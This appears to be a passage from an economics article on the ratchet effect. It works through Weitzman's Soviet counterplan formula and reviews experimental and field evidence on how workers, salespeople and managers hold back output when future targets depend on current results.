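For the formula to work, α must be smaller than β, and β smaller than γ. An extra unit then earns the enterprise more if it promised that unit, and failing to produce a promised unit costs it more than the promise earned. Soviet instructions required α to be at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above β.

Suppose the tentative target is 100 machines, the tentative fund is 1,000 roubles, and α, β and γ are 7, 10 and 13. The factory's managers know it can make 110, and it does.

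| Proposal | Planned fund | Adjustment at the end of the year | Final fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | +70 | 1,070 |
| 105 | 1,050 | +35 | 1,085 |
| 110 | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| 115 | 1,150 | −65 | 1,085 |
| 120 | 1,200 | −130 | 1,070 |

The fund is largest when the managers propose the number of machines they will actually make. Each machine they make but leave out of the proposal costs the fund 3 roubles, because it adds 7 instead of 10. Each machine they propose but fail to make also costs 3, because it adds 10 to the planned fund but the shortfall then takes away 13.

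When output is uncertain, managers have to weigh these two losses. Raising the proposal by one machine gains β − α if output turns out to be high enough, and loses γ − β if it does not. The best proposal is the one at which:

probability of meeting the proposal = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

With the coefficients above, this probability is 3/6, so the managers should propose a target they have an even chance of meeting. If the ministry raises γ to 20, the probability becomes 10/13, or 77%, and the managers propose a lower target. Managers who dislike risk will propose less than the formula indicates.

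Planners can use the coefficients to choose how cautious proposals should be. Weitzman suggested setting β in proportion to the social value of a promised unit, α to the value of an unexpected one and γ to the loss from an unexpected shortfall. The penalty γ should therefore be high for raw materials and basic parts, since shortages of these stop production in the industries that use them. He found no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the coefficients.

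### Why honest plans did not last

The calculation covers a single year and takes the tentative target as given. Suppose instead that the ministry sets next year's tentative target halfway between this year's and the factory's proposal, and keeps the tentative fund at 1,000. The factory gains 30 roubles this year by proposing 110 instead of 100. But next year's tentative target will be 105 instead of 100, which makes next year's fund 50 roubles smaller for any given proposal and output. At an interest rate of 10%, that loss is worth 45 roubles today. Smaller losses follow in later years, bringing the total to about 83 roubles in today's value, so the factory is no longer better off making the honest proposal.

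The ministry could ignore the proposal and base next year's tentative target on actual output. Managers would then have no reason to propose less than they expected to produce, but they would again have a reason to produce less. With the same adjustment weight and interest rate, an extra machine that the factory proposes and delivers earns 10 roubles this year and costs about 8.3 in later years, leaving only a sixth of the reward, the same share as under an ordinary bonus in the Weitzman setting. Under the counterplan formula, managers can therefore forecast output honestly while deliberately keeping it low.

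To limit this problem, the Soviet scheme was supposed to set each year's figures at the start of the five-year plan and not revise them. Weitzman thought the longer delay between good performance and higher targets made the problem "considerably less acute" but did not remove it. He left the problem out of his formal analysis.

A five-year commitment does not settle how targets will be set for the next plan. Suppose the planners use the final year as the base and add half of any extra output to each of the next five annual targets. An extra machine in the final year then earns 10 roubles but costs 5 roubles a year for the next five years, a loss worth about 19 roubles today. Managers could work at full capacity for most of the plan but would have a strong reason to hold back at the end.

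The commitment was also uncertain. The instructions vaguely allowed ministries to reassign targets in extraordinary situations, and Weitzman did not know whether they were leaving the coefficients alone. Some enterprises reportedly had trouble understanding the procedure, and planners were sometimes unsure how strictly to apply it when something unforeseen happened. Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but reserved judgement on how it would work.

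Counterplanning did not overcome the ratchet effect. Hewett (1984) judged in *Soviet Central Planning* that the Soviet economic system had resisted several concerted efforts to change it and was still essentially the system of the 1930s.

### Planners and managers in an experiment

It is hard to tell from Soviet factory records whether a manager held back because of future targets, since factories differed in many ways at once. In an experiment, researchers can set each firm's true capacity and see whether the player hides it. Charness and colleagues describe an early experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri in 1998, in which principals and agents interacted for two periods and only the agents knew their type. Most agents revealed their type in the first period, and principals often failed to take advantage of it. The game was complex and had no familiar setting, which may have made it hard for players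 to see what was at stake.

Charness and colleagues used a much simpler choice, in a game where a worker rents a food stall from a firm for a fee and keeps the revenue. An able worker earns 35 in the first stage by producing a lot and 22.5 by producing little, so hiding ability costs 12.5. In the second stage, which counts double, the firm sets a fee of 30 or 66, so an able worker who avoids the high fee saves 36. A firm that cannot tell workers apart does better with the low fee, because only a third of workers are able and the rest refuse the high fee. The researchers found substantial ratchet effects when workers and firms could not change partners.

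In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) ran an experiment in China, where some managers had dealt with planners. They recruited students, as well as executives from textile and pharmaceutical companies. One player, acting as a firm, chose how much to produce. Another, acting as the planner, then chose the schedule that would determine the firm's later pay. A productive firm could earn more at first by producing a lot, but it risked harsher terms later.

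The experiment varied the stakes and the wording of the instructions as well as the type of player. In some sessions, players could earn five times the standard amounts. The instructions used the terms "planner" and "manager" in some sessions but not in others.

Productive firms came to imitate less productive ones only gradually, and never completely. Players on both sides needed time to learn what followed when a firm revealed its productivity. The pattern was similar for students and managers and at both levels of pay, although the fivefold stakes produced significantly more strategic play at the start. The theory of hidden ability correctly predicted the direction in which behaviour moved, but it assumes that players understand the game from the beginning.

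Instructions that mentioned planners and managers made the managers play more strategically but had little effect on the students. The managers may have understood the game better once they recognised the situation. They may also have brought a habit from work. Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, reports that professionals sometimes behave in experiments as they would in their jobs, even when the game does not call for it. Either way, the managers' work experience made them more likely to conceal what a firm could do.

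## Measured output losses among workers, sales staff and managers

The players in the Chinese experiment could lose only what they might have earned in one session, but workers on piece rates, who earn a set price for each unit, can lose part of their wages for good if their employer cuts the price. Stanley Mathewson collected American workers' accounts of such cuts in *Restriction of Output Among Unorganized Workers* (1931) and concluded that they were the main reason workers held back. One worker, whom Bojilov and colleagues quote, had learned "never to work at anything like full capacity". *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) retells another of Mathewson's cases, in which a man who fitted brass plates in a woodworking plant found that he could easily beat the usual number. His fellow workers warned him that if the boss noticed, the whole group would have to match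 him and the rates would fall.

*Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952) describes two habits that the sociologist Donald Roy saw while working in a machine shop in the 1940s. On well-paid jobs, the men stopped at a level of earnings they thought safe, which is a ratchet effect. They also slowed down on badly paid jobs because extra effort would earn them almost nothing, but this is not a ratchet effect.

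According to the sociologist Dan Clawson, workers learned from experience that management would cut the rate if piecework paid more than a certain percentage above the ordinary day wage. A promise not to cut rates gave them little protection, because management could reclassify the job or give it to new workers at a lower rate. These accounts explain well why workers limited their output, but they do not show how much output the employer lost, because nobody knew how much the workers could have produced.

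### Stuffing envelopes for a falling rate

In a laboratory, researchers can assign ability or measure it. Charness and colleagues assigned it in their food-stall game. Competition nearly removed the ratchet effect there, even in markets that favoured firms, where workers have little bargaining power. People hide their ability in order to protect a future surplus, and workers who must compete for a job can expect little surplus, so they have little reason to hide their ability. Bojilov and colleagues suggest that competition may also explain why Allen and Lueck found so little sign of ratcheting in farm leases.

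To measure ability through real work, Cardella and Depew had students at Texas Tech University stuff and seal fundraising letters for the university's alumni association in two ten-minute periods. In the baseline condition, students earned 20 cents per letter in both periods, so they had no reason to hold back. They averaged 34.6 letters in the first period.

In the other conditions, the rate for the second period could fall to 10 cents if a student made more than 29 letters in the first, a limit that about three-quarters of the baseline students had exceeded. A student who could make 35 letters in the first period and 45 in the second would earn $11.50 by working at full speed throughout, but $14.80 by stopping at 29 in the first period and keeping the higher rate.

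| Rule for the second-period rate | Average letters in the first period | Share of students making 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 cents | 34.6 | 24% |
| 10 cents if the student made more than 29 | 29.4 | 71% |
| 10 cents if at least four in a group of seven made more than 29 | 33.5 | 29% |
| Same group rule, after three minutes of discussion | 31.7 | 53% |

When the rate depended on a student's own output, average output was 15% below the baseline. More than a third of the students made exactly 28 or 29 letters, compared with 2% in the baseline condition.

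The group rule largely removed the effect. A student who slowed down lost money immediately, while everyone in the group shared the benefit of keeping the rate at 20 cents, so each student had a reason to work at full speed and hope that others would slow down. The discussion did not change these incentives, and the students worked behind screens, so nobody could check whether anyone kept an agreement. Even so, median output fell to 29 letters, from 34 in the baseline condition. The difference in average output was less certain, with a p-value of 0.09. Cardella and Depew note that their rule made collusion fairly easy, since a group needed only four members to stay within the limit. Students might have found it harder to coordinate under a limit on the group's total output.

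Cardella and Depew also found that restricting output in the first period reduced later productivity, and they think less practice is the likely reason. Students in the baseline condition averaged 44.7 letters in the second period, 29% more than in the first, probably because practice had made them faster. A ratchet can therefore reduce workers' ability as well as their effort.

The students knew both the limit and the penalty in advance, so the experiment shows that people hold back when they understand the rule. It doesn't measure how often workers in ordinary jobs understand it.

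### Sales goals at a Chilean drinks company

The most detailed field evidence comes from CCU, a Chilean drinks company that bases half of each monthly goal on the last three months' sales and half on sales in the same month a year earlier. The weights sum to one, so selling one extra case adds one case in total to later goals. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a salesperson selling close to the goal loses about 95% of the reward for the extra case to these higher goals. Someone who planned to leave within a year would keep more, but fewer than one in a thousand permanent sales staff leave in a typical month.

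Until August 2016, the formula covered only about half of the sales force. Separate units sold beer and soft drinks in the large cities, and their supervisors set goals as they saw fit. CCU then merged these units into its central sales division, and the formula replaced the supervisors' judgement.

Bojilov and colleagues used records from 2015 to estimate how strongly each supervisor in the separate units had raised goals after good months. The average estimate was 0.62, so if one salesperson beat the monthly goal by 10 percentage points more than another, the next goal would rise by about 6 percentage points more. The estimates varied widely among supervisors, with a quarter below 0.37 and a quarter above 0.85.

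After the merger, everyone faced the same formula. Sales improved most among people whose old supervisors had ratcheted most, as expected if ratcheting had been holding sales back. For each standard deviation (0.34) of ratcheting under the old supervisor, sales rose by an additional 19% on average. The standard error of the main estimate implies a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 32%.

The 19% figure comes from comparing salespeople with one another and is not CCU's total gain. Average sales per person in the merged units rose by 9.6%, or by about 20% after adjustment for season and location. But the merger also changed logistics and daily tasks, so these increases may have had other causes. Comparing people within the merged units removes any effect the merger had on all of them equally.

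Bojilov and colleagues tested several other explanations. Supervisors' answers to a company survey about difficulties with the merger did not account for the result. Reassignments did not account for it either, although close to half of the affected salespeople changed supervisors that August. Net sales and profit margins rose along with total sales, so the salespeople had not simply given larger discounts. The salespeople adjusted within a month, and those without a university education responded much like the others.

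The weakest part of the study is its measure of ratcheting. Bojilov and colleagues also calculated it for supervisors in the central division, where the formula had already set all goals in 2015. These supervisors had no discretion, yet the estimates for them averaged 0.61 and varied as much as those in the separate units. Differences in sales growth can produce such variation even when everyone follows the same formula, so some of the variation in the separate units may also be unrelated to the supervisors. However, the estimates predicted later changes in sales only in the units where supervisors had set the goals, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

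A second estimate is that CCU's sales would rise by 34–39% if supervisors stopped ratcheting altogether. It is calculated by multiplying the effect by the average amount of ratcheting. Bojilov and colleagues call this an upper bound, because a company would have to promise credibly never to use past sales in setting goals. The figure is also an extrapolation, because CCU replaced one kind of ratcheting with another and the merged units never worked under goals that ignored past sales.

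The calculation also assumes that equal increases in ratcheting reduce sales by the same proportion. The researchers dropped this assumption by dividing supervisors into four equal groups according to how much they ratcheted. They estimated that sales were 69% higher in the lowest group than in the second, 28% higher in the second than in the third, and 8% higher in the third than in the highest. A simpler version of the analysis also found a large drop in sales from the lowest group to the second, but almost no difference between the middle groups and another large drop to the highest. Both versions imply that sales under the supervisors who ratcheted least were more than double those under the supervisors who ratcheted most. Differences this large are a reason for caution about the exact size of the effect, and 39% is an upper bound only if the effect is proportional.

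In a 2013 experiment at CCU, Brahm and Poblete raised salespeople's goals for one type of product and lowered them for another. The lower goal made extra sales of that product more rewarding. Salespeople whose supervisors did not ratchet goals shifted their effort towards the product with the lower goal, while those whose supervisors ratcheted strongly shifted away from it. The experiment measured how people divided their effort, so it could not show how much ratcheting reduced total output.

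In 2017, after the merger, leaders of a union at CCU complained in a negotiating document that the company's goal-setting acted as a "brake on sales". In it, one salesperson said, "I just meet the goals". The union leaders had an interest in easier goals, and Bojilov and colleagues could not publish the document because it was confidential. But the complaint fits the formula, which makes goals predictable without making extra sales much more rewarding.

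### Why sales slow down near the goal

Bojilov and colleagues also looked at 507,152 records of daily beer and soft drink sales from March 2017 to June 2019, when the whole sales force was on the formula. They compared each salesperson's sales on a given day with the share of the monthly goal already reached by that morning, allowing for the day of the month and the person's usual sales.

| Share of the monthly goal already reached | Daily sales compared with days below 80% |
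|---|---|
| 80–90% | 8.3% lower |
| 90–100% | 11.8% lower |
| 100–110% | 18.1% lower |
| 110–120% | 23.4% lower |
| More than 120% | 27.0% lower |

The researchers see this slowdown as a sign that salespeople hold back to avoid higher goals. However, CCU also caps the commission, which starts at about 75% of the goal, rises along an S-shaped curve, and stops rising at 125%. Beyond that point, salespeople earn no more of this commission for selling another case, so they would have less reason to sell more even if future goals did not depend on current sales. The curve flattens before the cap, so the cap could explain much of the slowdown above 100%.

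The cap is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown between 80% and 100%. An S-shaped curve between 75% and 125% is usually steepest near the middle, so each extra case should earn more as the salesperson approaches the goal. If only this month's pay mattered, sales should speed up. But the cap could still matter to people who look ahead. A salesperson who has reached 90% of the goal by the middle of the month is on course to pass 125%, and can slow down early without losing any commission.

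Ratcheting alone does not predict a slowdown near the goal either. CCU's formula uses total monthly sales, so a case sold on the 2nd of the month raises later goals by as much as a case sold on the 28th, and people have a reason to sell less all month. A slowdown appears when the immediate reward for another case shrinks while its effect on future goals stays the same. The cap and the ratchet may therefore cause the slowdown together, but the daily figures do not show how much each contributes.

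Bojilov and colleagues considered a different objection, that customers may have bought all they need by the time a salesperson reaches the goal. They replied that customers can buy at any time and that sales are 15% higher in the last four days than in the middle of the month. This does not address the cap. Comparing sales just below and just above 125% would be more informative, but the study's top category starts at 120%. Daily sales in that category are only 27% lower, so salespeople clearly keep selling for other reasons as well.

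The 19% estimate does not depend on these daily figures. CCU used the same commission curve and cap in all units before and after August 2016, so the cap alone does not explain why sales rose most among people who had worked under the strictest supervisors.

### Tree planters, teachers and complicated bonuses

Charles Bellemare and Bruce Shearer tested ratcheting in a working company by changing what its workers expected. In *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (2014), tree planters on piece rates learned that the company would raise the rate if average productivity in the first few days was below a benchmark, so a slow start could earn them more per tree later. In another version of the test, planters started on an unusually high rate and heard that the company would lower it if they earned too much. Bojilov and colleagues, summarising this research and a 2022 paper by Shearer, report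 that planters reduced their effort by around 20%.

This loss is larger than the 15% among the students with individual limits, although the planters depended on the work for their living. But the company had told the planters explicitly that their results would affect the rate, and the trial lasted only a few days. The result shows how workers respond to a clear link between output and later pay, but it may not apply when an employer adjusts rates gradually without telling them.

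Schools can face a similar incentive when their bonuses depend on improvement. Suppose a school earns a bonus if its pupils score at least 5 points more than they did the year before. If teachers raise the average from 60 to 70 instead of 65, the school earns the same bonus, but its next target is 75 instead of 70. Hugh Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, studied a scheme that based growth targets on earlier scores. He found lower pupil performance where the incentive to hold back was stronger. This is consistent with teachers reducing their effort, but he inferred the reduction from schools' test scores and could not observe what individual teachers contributed.

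In all these cases, people hold back only if they notice that success now will make things harder later. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports field and laboratory experiments in which workers often missed this when a scheme was complicated, and so worked harder than they would have if they had fully understood their incentives. The extra effort improved efficiency and gave the employer more output, but the workers did not expect the harder targets that followed. In the example based on Weitzman's model, managers who overlooked the reset rule would make 110 machines instead of 102.

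Experience may explain why CCU's sales staff behaved differently. The workers in the field study by Abeler and colleagues were new to their jobs, while most of the salespeople had dealt with ratcheted goals for years. Workers at CCU also had few comparable employers to move to, since the company is the largest in its industry. A complicated rule may therefore hide the ratchet for a while, but an employer cannot count on this with permanent staff who can explain the danger to each other, as the woodworker's colleagues did for him in one conversation.

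### Managers whose targets rise but feel easier

A company can also ratchet targets without discouraging anyone. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) argue in *The Ratchet Effect* that this is normal among senior managers and executives. They used a mathematical model to show that the tests in earlier studies can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists.

An example shows how this mistake can happen. Suppose a division has a profit target of 100 and earns 110, and its owners raise the next target to 105. If the extra 10 came from a new customer who will keep buying, the manager can earn 110 again with the same effort, so the new target is higher but easier to reach. If the extra 10 came from a year of exhausting work, profit will return to 100 when the manager works normally again, and the new target is harder to reach. A researcher who sees only the two targets and the first year's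 profit cannot tell which has happened.

If profit falls back to 100 the following year, the manager may be holding back to keep later targets low, or a temporary rise in demand may have ended. A test that always counts such a fall as deliberate will overcount ratchet effects.

Matějka and colleagues therefore examined how difficult managers found their targets. If success leads to harder targets, managers should report greater difficulty after a good year. Nine annual surveys between 2011 and 2019 showed that owners did raise targets after good performance, but managers then found the new targets easier to reach. Matějka and colleagues concluded that the ratchet effect does not undermine these managers' incentives.

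Target difficulty fell more where successful managers had more private information about future performance, and where long-term commitments were more credible. Both findings fit the idea that owners let successful managers keep part of what they gain. Owners may set a target that leaves some slack because they know less than the manager about next year's prospects, or they may leave slack deliberately to keep the manager's trust.

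Perceived difficulty is closer to what matters for incentives than the target itself, but it is still an opinion, and managers who have just had a good year may simply feel more confident. Chance variation in difficulty would probably have worked against the finding, though, because managers are more likely to do well in a year when their target happens to be easy, and the next target would then tend to feel harder.

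A larger difficulty is that the average effect of success on the next target may differ from the effect of extra effort. Suppose three out of four good years come from lasting growth, which makes the next target easier by 5, and one comes from extra effort alone, which makes it harder by 5. On average, targets become easier by 2.5 after a good year, but every manager who considers working harder still expects the extra effort to lead to a harder target. To rule out a ratchet effect, a researcher would have to separate these two sources of success.

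Easier targets are also compatible with holding back, since an agent who successfully hides ability should, in theory, end up with comfortable ones. If the manager in the example could have earned 120 but stopped at 110, the new target of 105 would seem easy. The surveys therefore give good reason to doubt that rising targets burden successful managers, but weaker reason to conclude that those managers do all they can.

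### Why the findings may differ

Much of the disagreement may reflect differences between the jobs. A division manager who wins a major customer or replaces an inefficient plant can benefit for years if owners add only part of the improvement to each new target. A drinks salesperson has to visit the same shops every month and persuade them to order again. Good sales results probably depend more on repeated effort than a manager's do, so a higher goal is more likely to be harder to meet.

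CCU also resets its goals every month, while many senior managers have annual targets. More frequent resets leave the agent with less of the bonus. Managers may also want to impress other employers, but few employers are likely to compete for a CCU salesperson.

Supervisors also differ, even within one kind of job. According to SF Magazine's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect*, Jasmijn Bol and Jeremy Lill found that trust helps keep employees working hard after they reach their targets. *How do targets shape trust and motivation*, a page on Bol's website, reports that managers build about 27% of past performance into new targets when trust is high and 60% when it is low. If these figures are adjustment weights, Weitzman's formula with a 10% interest rate implies that an agent keeps 27% of a bonus when trust is high and 14% when it is low. High trust would then nearly double the incentive, but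 an agent whose extra output came from effort alone would still lose most of the bonus.

Employees also differ in how they react to the same rule. In *Determinants of the ratchet effect*, Brück, Knauer and colleagues surveyed bank employees to find out what strengthens or weakens the effect, and found a link to risk aversion.

The studies also differ in what they measure. The CCU study measured what happened to sales when the reset rule changed, while Matějka and colleagues examined how managers felt about their targets under rules their companies had chosen, perhaps because those rules suited the companies. If a company changed the rule for its managers and surveyed them before and after, it could show whether output rises even among managers who already consider their targets easy.

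## Why standards rise when increases stick and cuts do not

If owners raise a target after good years but don't lower it after bad ones, luck is enough to push it above what a manager normally achieves. This can happen even if the manager's work doesn't improve and the owners don't intend to set a stricter standard.

The ministry adds a share a of any surplus to the factory's target and takes off a share c of any shortfall. In the symmetric reset rule, both shares equal λ. Here a is 0.2 and c is 0.1, so the ministry responds more strongly to surpluses. The factory's output is normally distributed with a mean of 110 machines and a standard deviation of 10, and luck in one year doesn't affect the next.

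If the target starts at 110, the factory beats it in half of all years, by 8 machines on average, and misses it in the other half, also by 8 on average. An average good year adds 1.6 to the target and an average bad year removes 0.8. The target therefore rises by about 0.4 a year at first, although the factory has not changed. With σ for the standard deviation of output, the general formula for a target that starts at the mean is:

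expected rise in the first period = 0.4 × (a − c) × σ

The rise slows as the target moves above average output, because surpluses become smaller and rarer while shortfalls become larger and more common. At a target of 112.8, the surplus averages 2.8 machines and the shortfall 5.5, counting years without one as zero. The average raise, a fifth of the surplus, then about equals the average cut, a tenth of the shortfall, so the target settles around this level, 0.28σ above the mean.

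When the steps are small, the resting point depends only on the ratio of a to c. If the ministry used 0.02 and 0.01, the target would approach the same level about ten times as slowly. Larger steps make the target fluctuate more, which raises its average somewhat.

| How strongly the ministry raises the target, compared with how strongly it cuts | Where the target settles | Distance above the mean | Share of years in which the factory meets it |
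|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 110.0 | 0 | 50% |
| Twice as strongly | 112.8 | 0.28σ | 39% |
| Three times | 114.4 | 0.44σ | 33% |
| Ten times | 119.0 | 0.90σ | 18% |
| A hundred times | 127.2 | 1.72σ | 4% |

Even very small cuts eventually stop the target from climbing, but without any cuts it keeps rising. If the ministry always sets the target at the factory's best result so far, after 10 years the target is on average 1.54σ above the mean, or 125.4 machines. After 100 years it is 2.51σ above, or 135.1, and after 1,000 years 3.24σ above. New records become rarer, since the chance that the next result beats the previous 10 is one in 11, and the chance that it beats the previous 100 is one in 101. But with normally distributed output another record is always possible, and a bad year never lowers the target. Adding only part of each surplus to the target slows the climb but doesn't end it.

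A real plant has a physical limit, so the standard would stop rising at the output of a perfect year. That limit would barely help managers, because they would miss such a target almost every year.

The bias also grows with σ. Under the same rule, a shop whose sales vary twice as much as another's ends up with a target twice as far above its average, even if both sell the same amount over time. A principal can reduce the bias by averaging results over longer periods. The average of four independent years varies half as much as a single year's output, so a ministry that reset the target from four-year averages would halve the bias.

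### Why an ordinary year tends to follow a record

If the factory makes 130 machines in one year, the best forecast for the next is still 110, and the chance of reaching 130 again is about 2%. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of less extreme results to follow extreme ones. It happens because an exceptional result is usually partly due to luck, which does not carry over to the next result. Francis Galton described it in 1886 after comparing the heights of parents with those of their grown children.

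When factories also differ in ability, part of a good result carries over to the next year. Suppose the average across factories is 110, and lasting differences between factories and yearly luck contribute equally to the variance of results. The best forecast for a factory that made 130 is then 120, and the best forecast for one that made 90 is 100. If the ministry uses last year's output as the new target, the first factory will miss by 10 on average and the second will beat its target by 10. The ministry might conclude that success had made the first factory's managers lazy, or that they were holding back. Matějka and colleagues looked at how difficult managers found their targets partly because a fall after a good year is weak evidence of either.

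Regression to the mean can also make refusing to cut targets look effective. If the factory makes only 95 machines and the ministry keeps the target at 110, there is a 93% chance that output will be higher the next year, and the ministry may credit its own firmness. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a similar mistake by flight instructors, who noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for an excellent landing and better after criticism for a poor one. The instructors concluded that criticism worked and praise did harm, but chance would have produced both changes even if they had said nothing.

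### When raising more than cutting is reasonable

In the factory calculation, every surplus and shortfall is luck. If surpluses tend to last and shortfalls do not, a principal should respond more strongly to surpluses. Aranda and colleagues explain that accounting can create this difference, because accountants tend to record expected losses at once but wait to record gains until they are more certain. Suppose a division that normally earns 100 writes off 20 of obsolete stock and reports 80. It can earn 100 again the next year, so its owners have no reason to cut the target. A gain certain enough to record is more likely to last.

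Aranda and colleagues also suggest that small cuts to targets encourage managers to look for lasting improvements. A manager who beats the target with a single large order gets a higher target and then has to meet it without the order. If the owners are slow to lower the target again, the manager loses more in later bonuses. A better production line would keep helping the manager meet the higher target.

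The cost can exceed the bonus. Suppose the target equals the factory's normal output, the ministry pays a bonus b for each machine above target and deducts b for each machine below it, and the managers make one extra machine in a single year. The target rises by a, and each later year's shortfall reduces the remaining increase by the share c. At an interest rate r, the managers keep:

net reward for one extra machine = b × (r + c − a)/(r + c)

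If a and c both equal λ, managers keep r/(r + λ) of the bonus, which is Weitzman's result. With r at 0.1, a at 0.2 and c at 0.1, they keep nothing. If a rises to 0.4 and c stays at 0.1, an extra machine earns them 10 this year but costs them 20 in later years. If the ministry never cuts the target, the later cost is 40. Under such a rule, a lucky year leaves managers worse off overall.

### How budgets respond to good and bad years

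Leone and Rock (2002), in *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting*, used internal data from one company to estimate separately how budgets responded to surpluses (a) and to shortfalls (c). Budgets rose more after a surplus than they fell after a shortfall of the same size, so a was larger than c. Kwon and colleagues describe this as the usual pattern and also cite a 2017 study by Kim and Shin.

Leone and Rock linked the difference to how long changes in profit lasted. Increases tended to be permanent, so the company had reason to build more of them into its budgets. On that reading, the difference is closer to sensible forecasting than to the lucky climb in the factory example. To show that targets had drifted too high, a researcher would also need to find that managers missed them more often than their normal results would explain.

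The managers' bookkeeping suggests that they understood the rule. Leone and Rock examined discretionary accruals, the accounting estimates that let managers move profit between years. For example, a manager who underestimates how many customers will fail to pay can report 10 more profit this year, but will report 10 less next year when the debts go bad. If half of this year's surplus is added to the next target, the manager starts next year 15 behind, 10 from the accounting and 5 from the higher target. Leone and Rock found that the asymmetric budgets discouraged managers from inflating profit this way, and that managers instead used accruals to offset temporary changes in earnings.

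Such smoothing also weakens the effect of luck on targets. If managers halve the variation in reported profit by moving some of it from good years to bad ones, the bias in the factory example also falls by half. The company loses no output, but its owners get a less accurate picture of each year's performance. Managers can also avoid a surplus by selling less, which does harm the company.

### Slower sales at the end of the year

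Late in the year, managers know roughly how far they will exceed their targets. Suppose a shop has a yearly sales target of 400 and normally sells 100 a quarter. If it has sold 330 after three quarters, a normal final quarter would bring the total to 430. The manager can instead sell only 80 that quarter, which still beats the target by 10 and keeps next year's target from being based on 430.

In *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, Bouwens and Kroos (2011) found this pattern among retail shop managers. Those who had done well in the first three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth. Managers who did so were also more likely to beat the next year's target, which the company based on the current year's sales.

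*The Incentive Effects of Performance Measures and Target Setting*, a thesis by Kroos, reports that the company used subjective appraisals as well as current sales to set targets that would challenge each manager individually, and that it tried to limit managers' ability to manipulate their results. Managers who were doing well still slowed down at the end of the year.

Regression to the mean could produce both patterns even if no manager held back on purpose. Shops that had been lucky for nine months would tend to sell less in the last three. Among those shops, the ones whose sales were weak in the final quarter through bad luck would get lower targets and then find them easier to beat. Showing that managers held back deliberately therefore requires a slowdown that is larger than chance would produce, or that appears mainly where managers have something to gain.

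Some evidence suggests that reversals in performance depend on what managers stand to gain. *Economic Determinants and Consequences of Performance Target Difficulty* studied earnings targets in annual bonus plans. Moderately challenging targets were associated with unusual fourth-quarter reversals, particularly falls after an exceptionally good third quarter. Luck should fade at the same rate however difficult the target is, so chance alone does not explain this pattern. However, companies with moderate targets may also differ from others in ways that affect their quarterly results.

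Bol and Lill's finding that trust is linked to effort also suggests that managers hold back to avoid higher targets. SF Magazine reports that bank managers who had already met their yearly target and had little trust in their supervisor performed at 87% of the previous quarter's level, while more trusting managers worked more steadily. Regression to the mean would affect both groups, so the difference between them is better evidence of holding back than the fall to 87%.

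Makarem and Roberts, in *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Boosts*, studied whole companies that were well ahead of last year's earnings after three quarters. These companies reduced their earnings before the year ended through real business decisions, and showed no sign of using accruals to do so. One such decision would be to bring forward advertising that could have waited. The companies may also want to avoid raising investors' expectations, so their behaviour cannot be attributed entirely to internal targets.

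### Profitable companies do the opposite

Leone and Rock studied a single company, as did Bouwens and Kroos. *Earnings targets and annual bonus incentives* (Indjejikian, Matějka and colleagues, 2014) used a survey of many companies and found that the direction of the asymmetry depended on profitability. Low-profitability firms commonly raised earnings targets after managers met or beat them, and rarely lowered them after a miss. High-profitability firms commonly lowered targets after a miss and rarely raised them after a success.

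*Earnings Targets and Annual Bonus Incentives* (Indjejikian, Matějka and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the study, describes the survey, which ran from May to July 2009, during a severe recession. The final sample had 666 companies and business units with sales of at least $10 million. Most were private companies, and most respondents were chief financial officers. They reported the 2008 target, the 2008 result and the 2009 budget. The researchers expressed each figure as a percentage of 2008 sales to compare large and small companies.

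Regression to the mean could explain part of the pattern. Suppose companies in an industry earn 6% of sales on average, and a company's expected distance from that average shrinks by a third each year. A company that earns 12% against a target of 10% can expect to earn 10% next year, so its owners have no reason to raise the target. One that earns 3% against a target of 4% can expect to earn 4%, so its owners have no reason to lower the target. Owners who set targets by forecasting accurately would therefore seem lenient towards profitable companies and strict towards weak ones.

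Forecasting does not seem to be the whole explanation, because it would make the new targets equally hard to meet in both groups. The 2012 version reports that well-performing managers were 11% more likely to meet their 2009 targets than poorly performing ones, even after allowing for how each had done against the 2008 target. Managers who had beaten the 2008 target were 22% more likely to meet the next one than those who had missed it. These likelihoods are the respondents' own estimates, and people in successful companies may be more optimistic. But the difference is large, and it is the opposite of what full ratcheting would produce if results were mostly luck. If every target equalled the previous result and output varied by chance alone, a manager who had just beaten a target would have a one-in-three chance of beating the next, compared with two in three for a manager who had just missed.

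Indjejikian and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that companies make only limited use of past performance when setting targets, as if they had promised to let successful managers keep part of their gains. Targets stay relatively easy for some managers and difficult for others from year to year. The 2012 version also cites a 2002 study by Indjejikian and Nanda, which found that executives with unusually high bonuses in one year were more likely to receive them in the next.

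Some targets were too strict because owners would not lower them below zero. Few companies set a negative target, even in the recession, and an unusually large number set theirs at zero or just above. Indjejikian and colleagues found that zero targets were 24% less likely to be within reach than other targets. If a company expects a loss equal to 3% of sales and gets a target of zero, its standard is stricter than its prospects justify, even though nobody has raised it. They suggest that avoiding negative targets may also save cash and spare companies shareholder complaints about bonuses paid for losses.

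### What becomes of the claim that targets only go up

A familiar piece of business advice is never to beat a budget, because the next one will be tougher. Van der Stede, one of the researchers, calls this "only half true at best" in his brief for LSE Accounting, because the survey supports it for the less successful managers but not for the successful ones.

Averaging the two groups would hide this difference. Suppose weak companies add 15% of each surplus to the target and remove 5% of each shortfall, while profitable companies add 5% and remove 15%. On average, companies add 10% and remove 10%, which looks like a neutral rule. Under the assumptions of the factory example, however, targets settle 0.44σ above normal results in weak companies and 0.44σ below them in profitable ones. At an interest rate of 10%, a manager in a profitable company keeps 80% of the bonus for a one-time extra unit,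 and a manager in a weak company keeps nothing. Using the average rates for both groups would give 50% for each manager.

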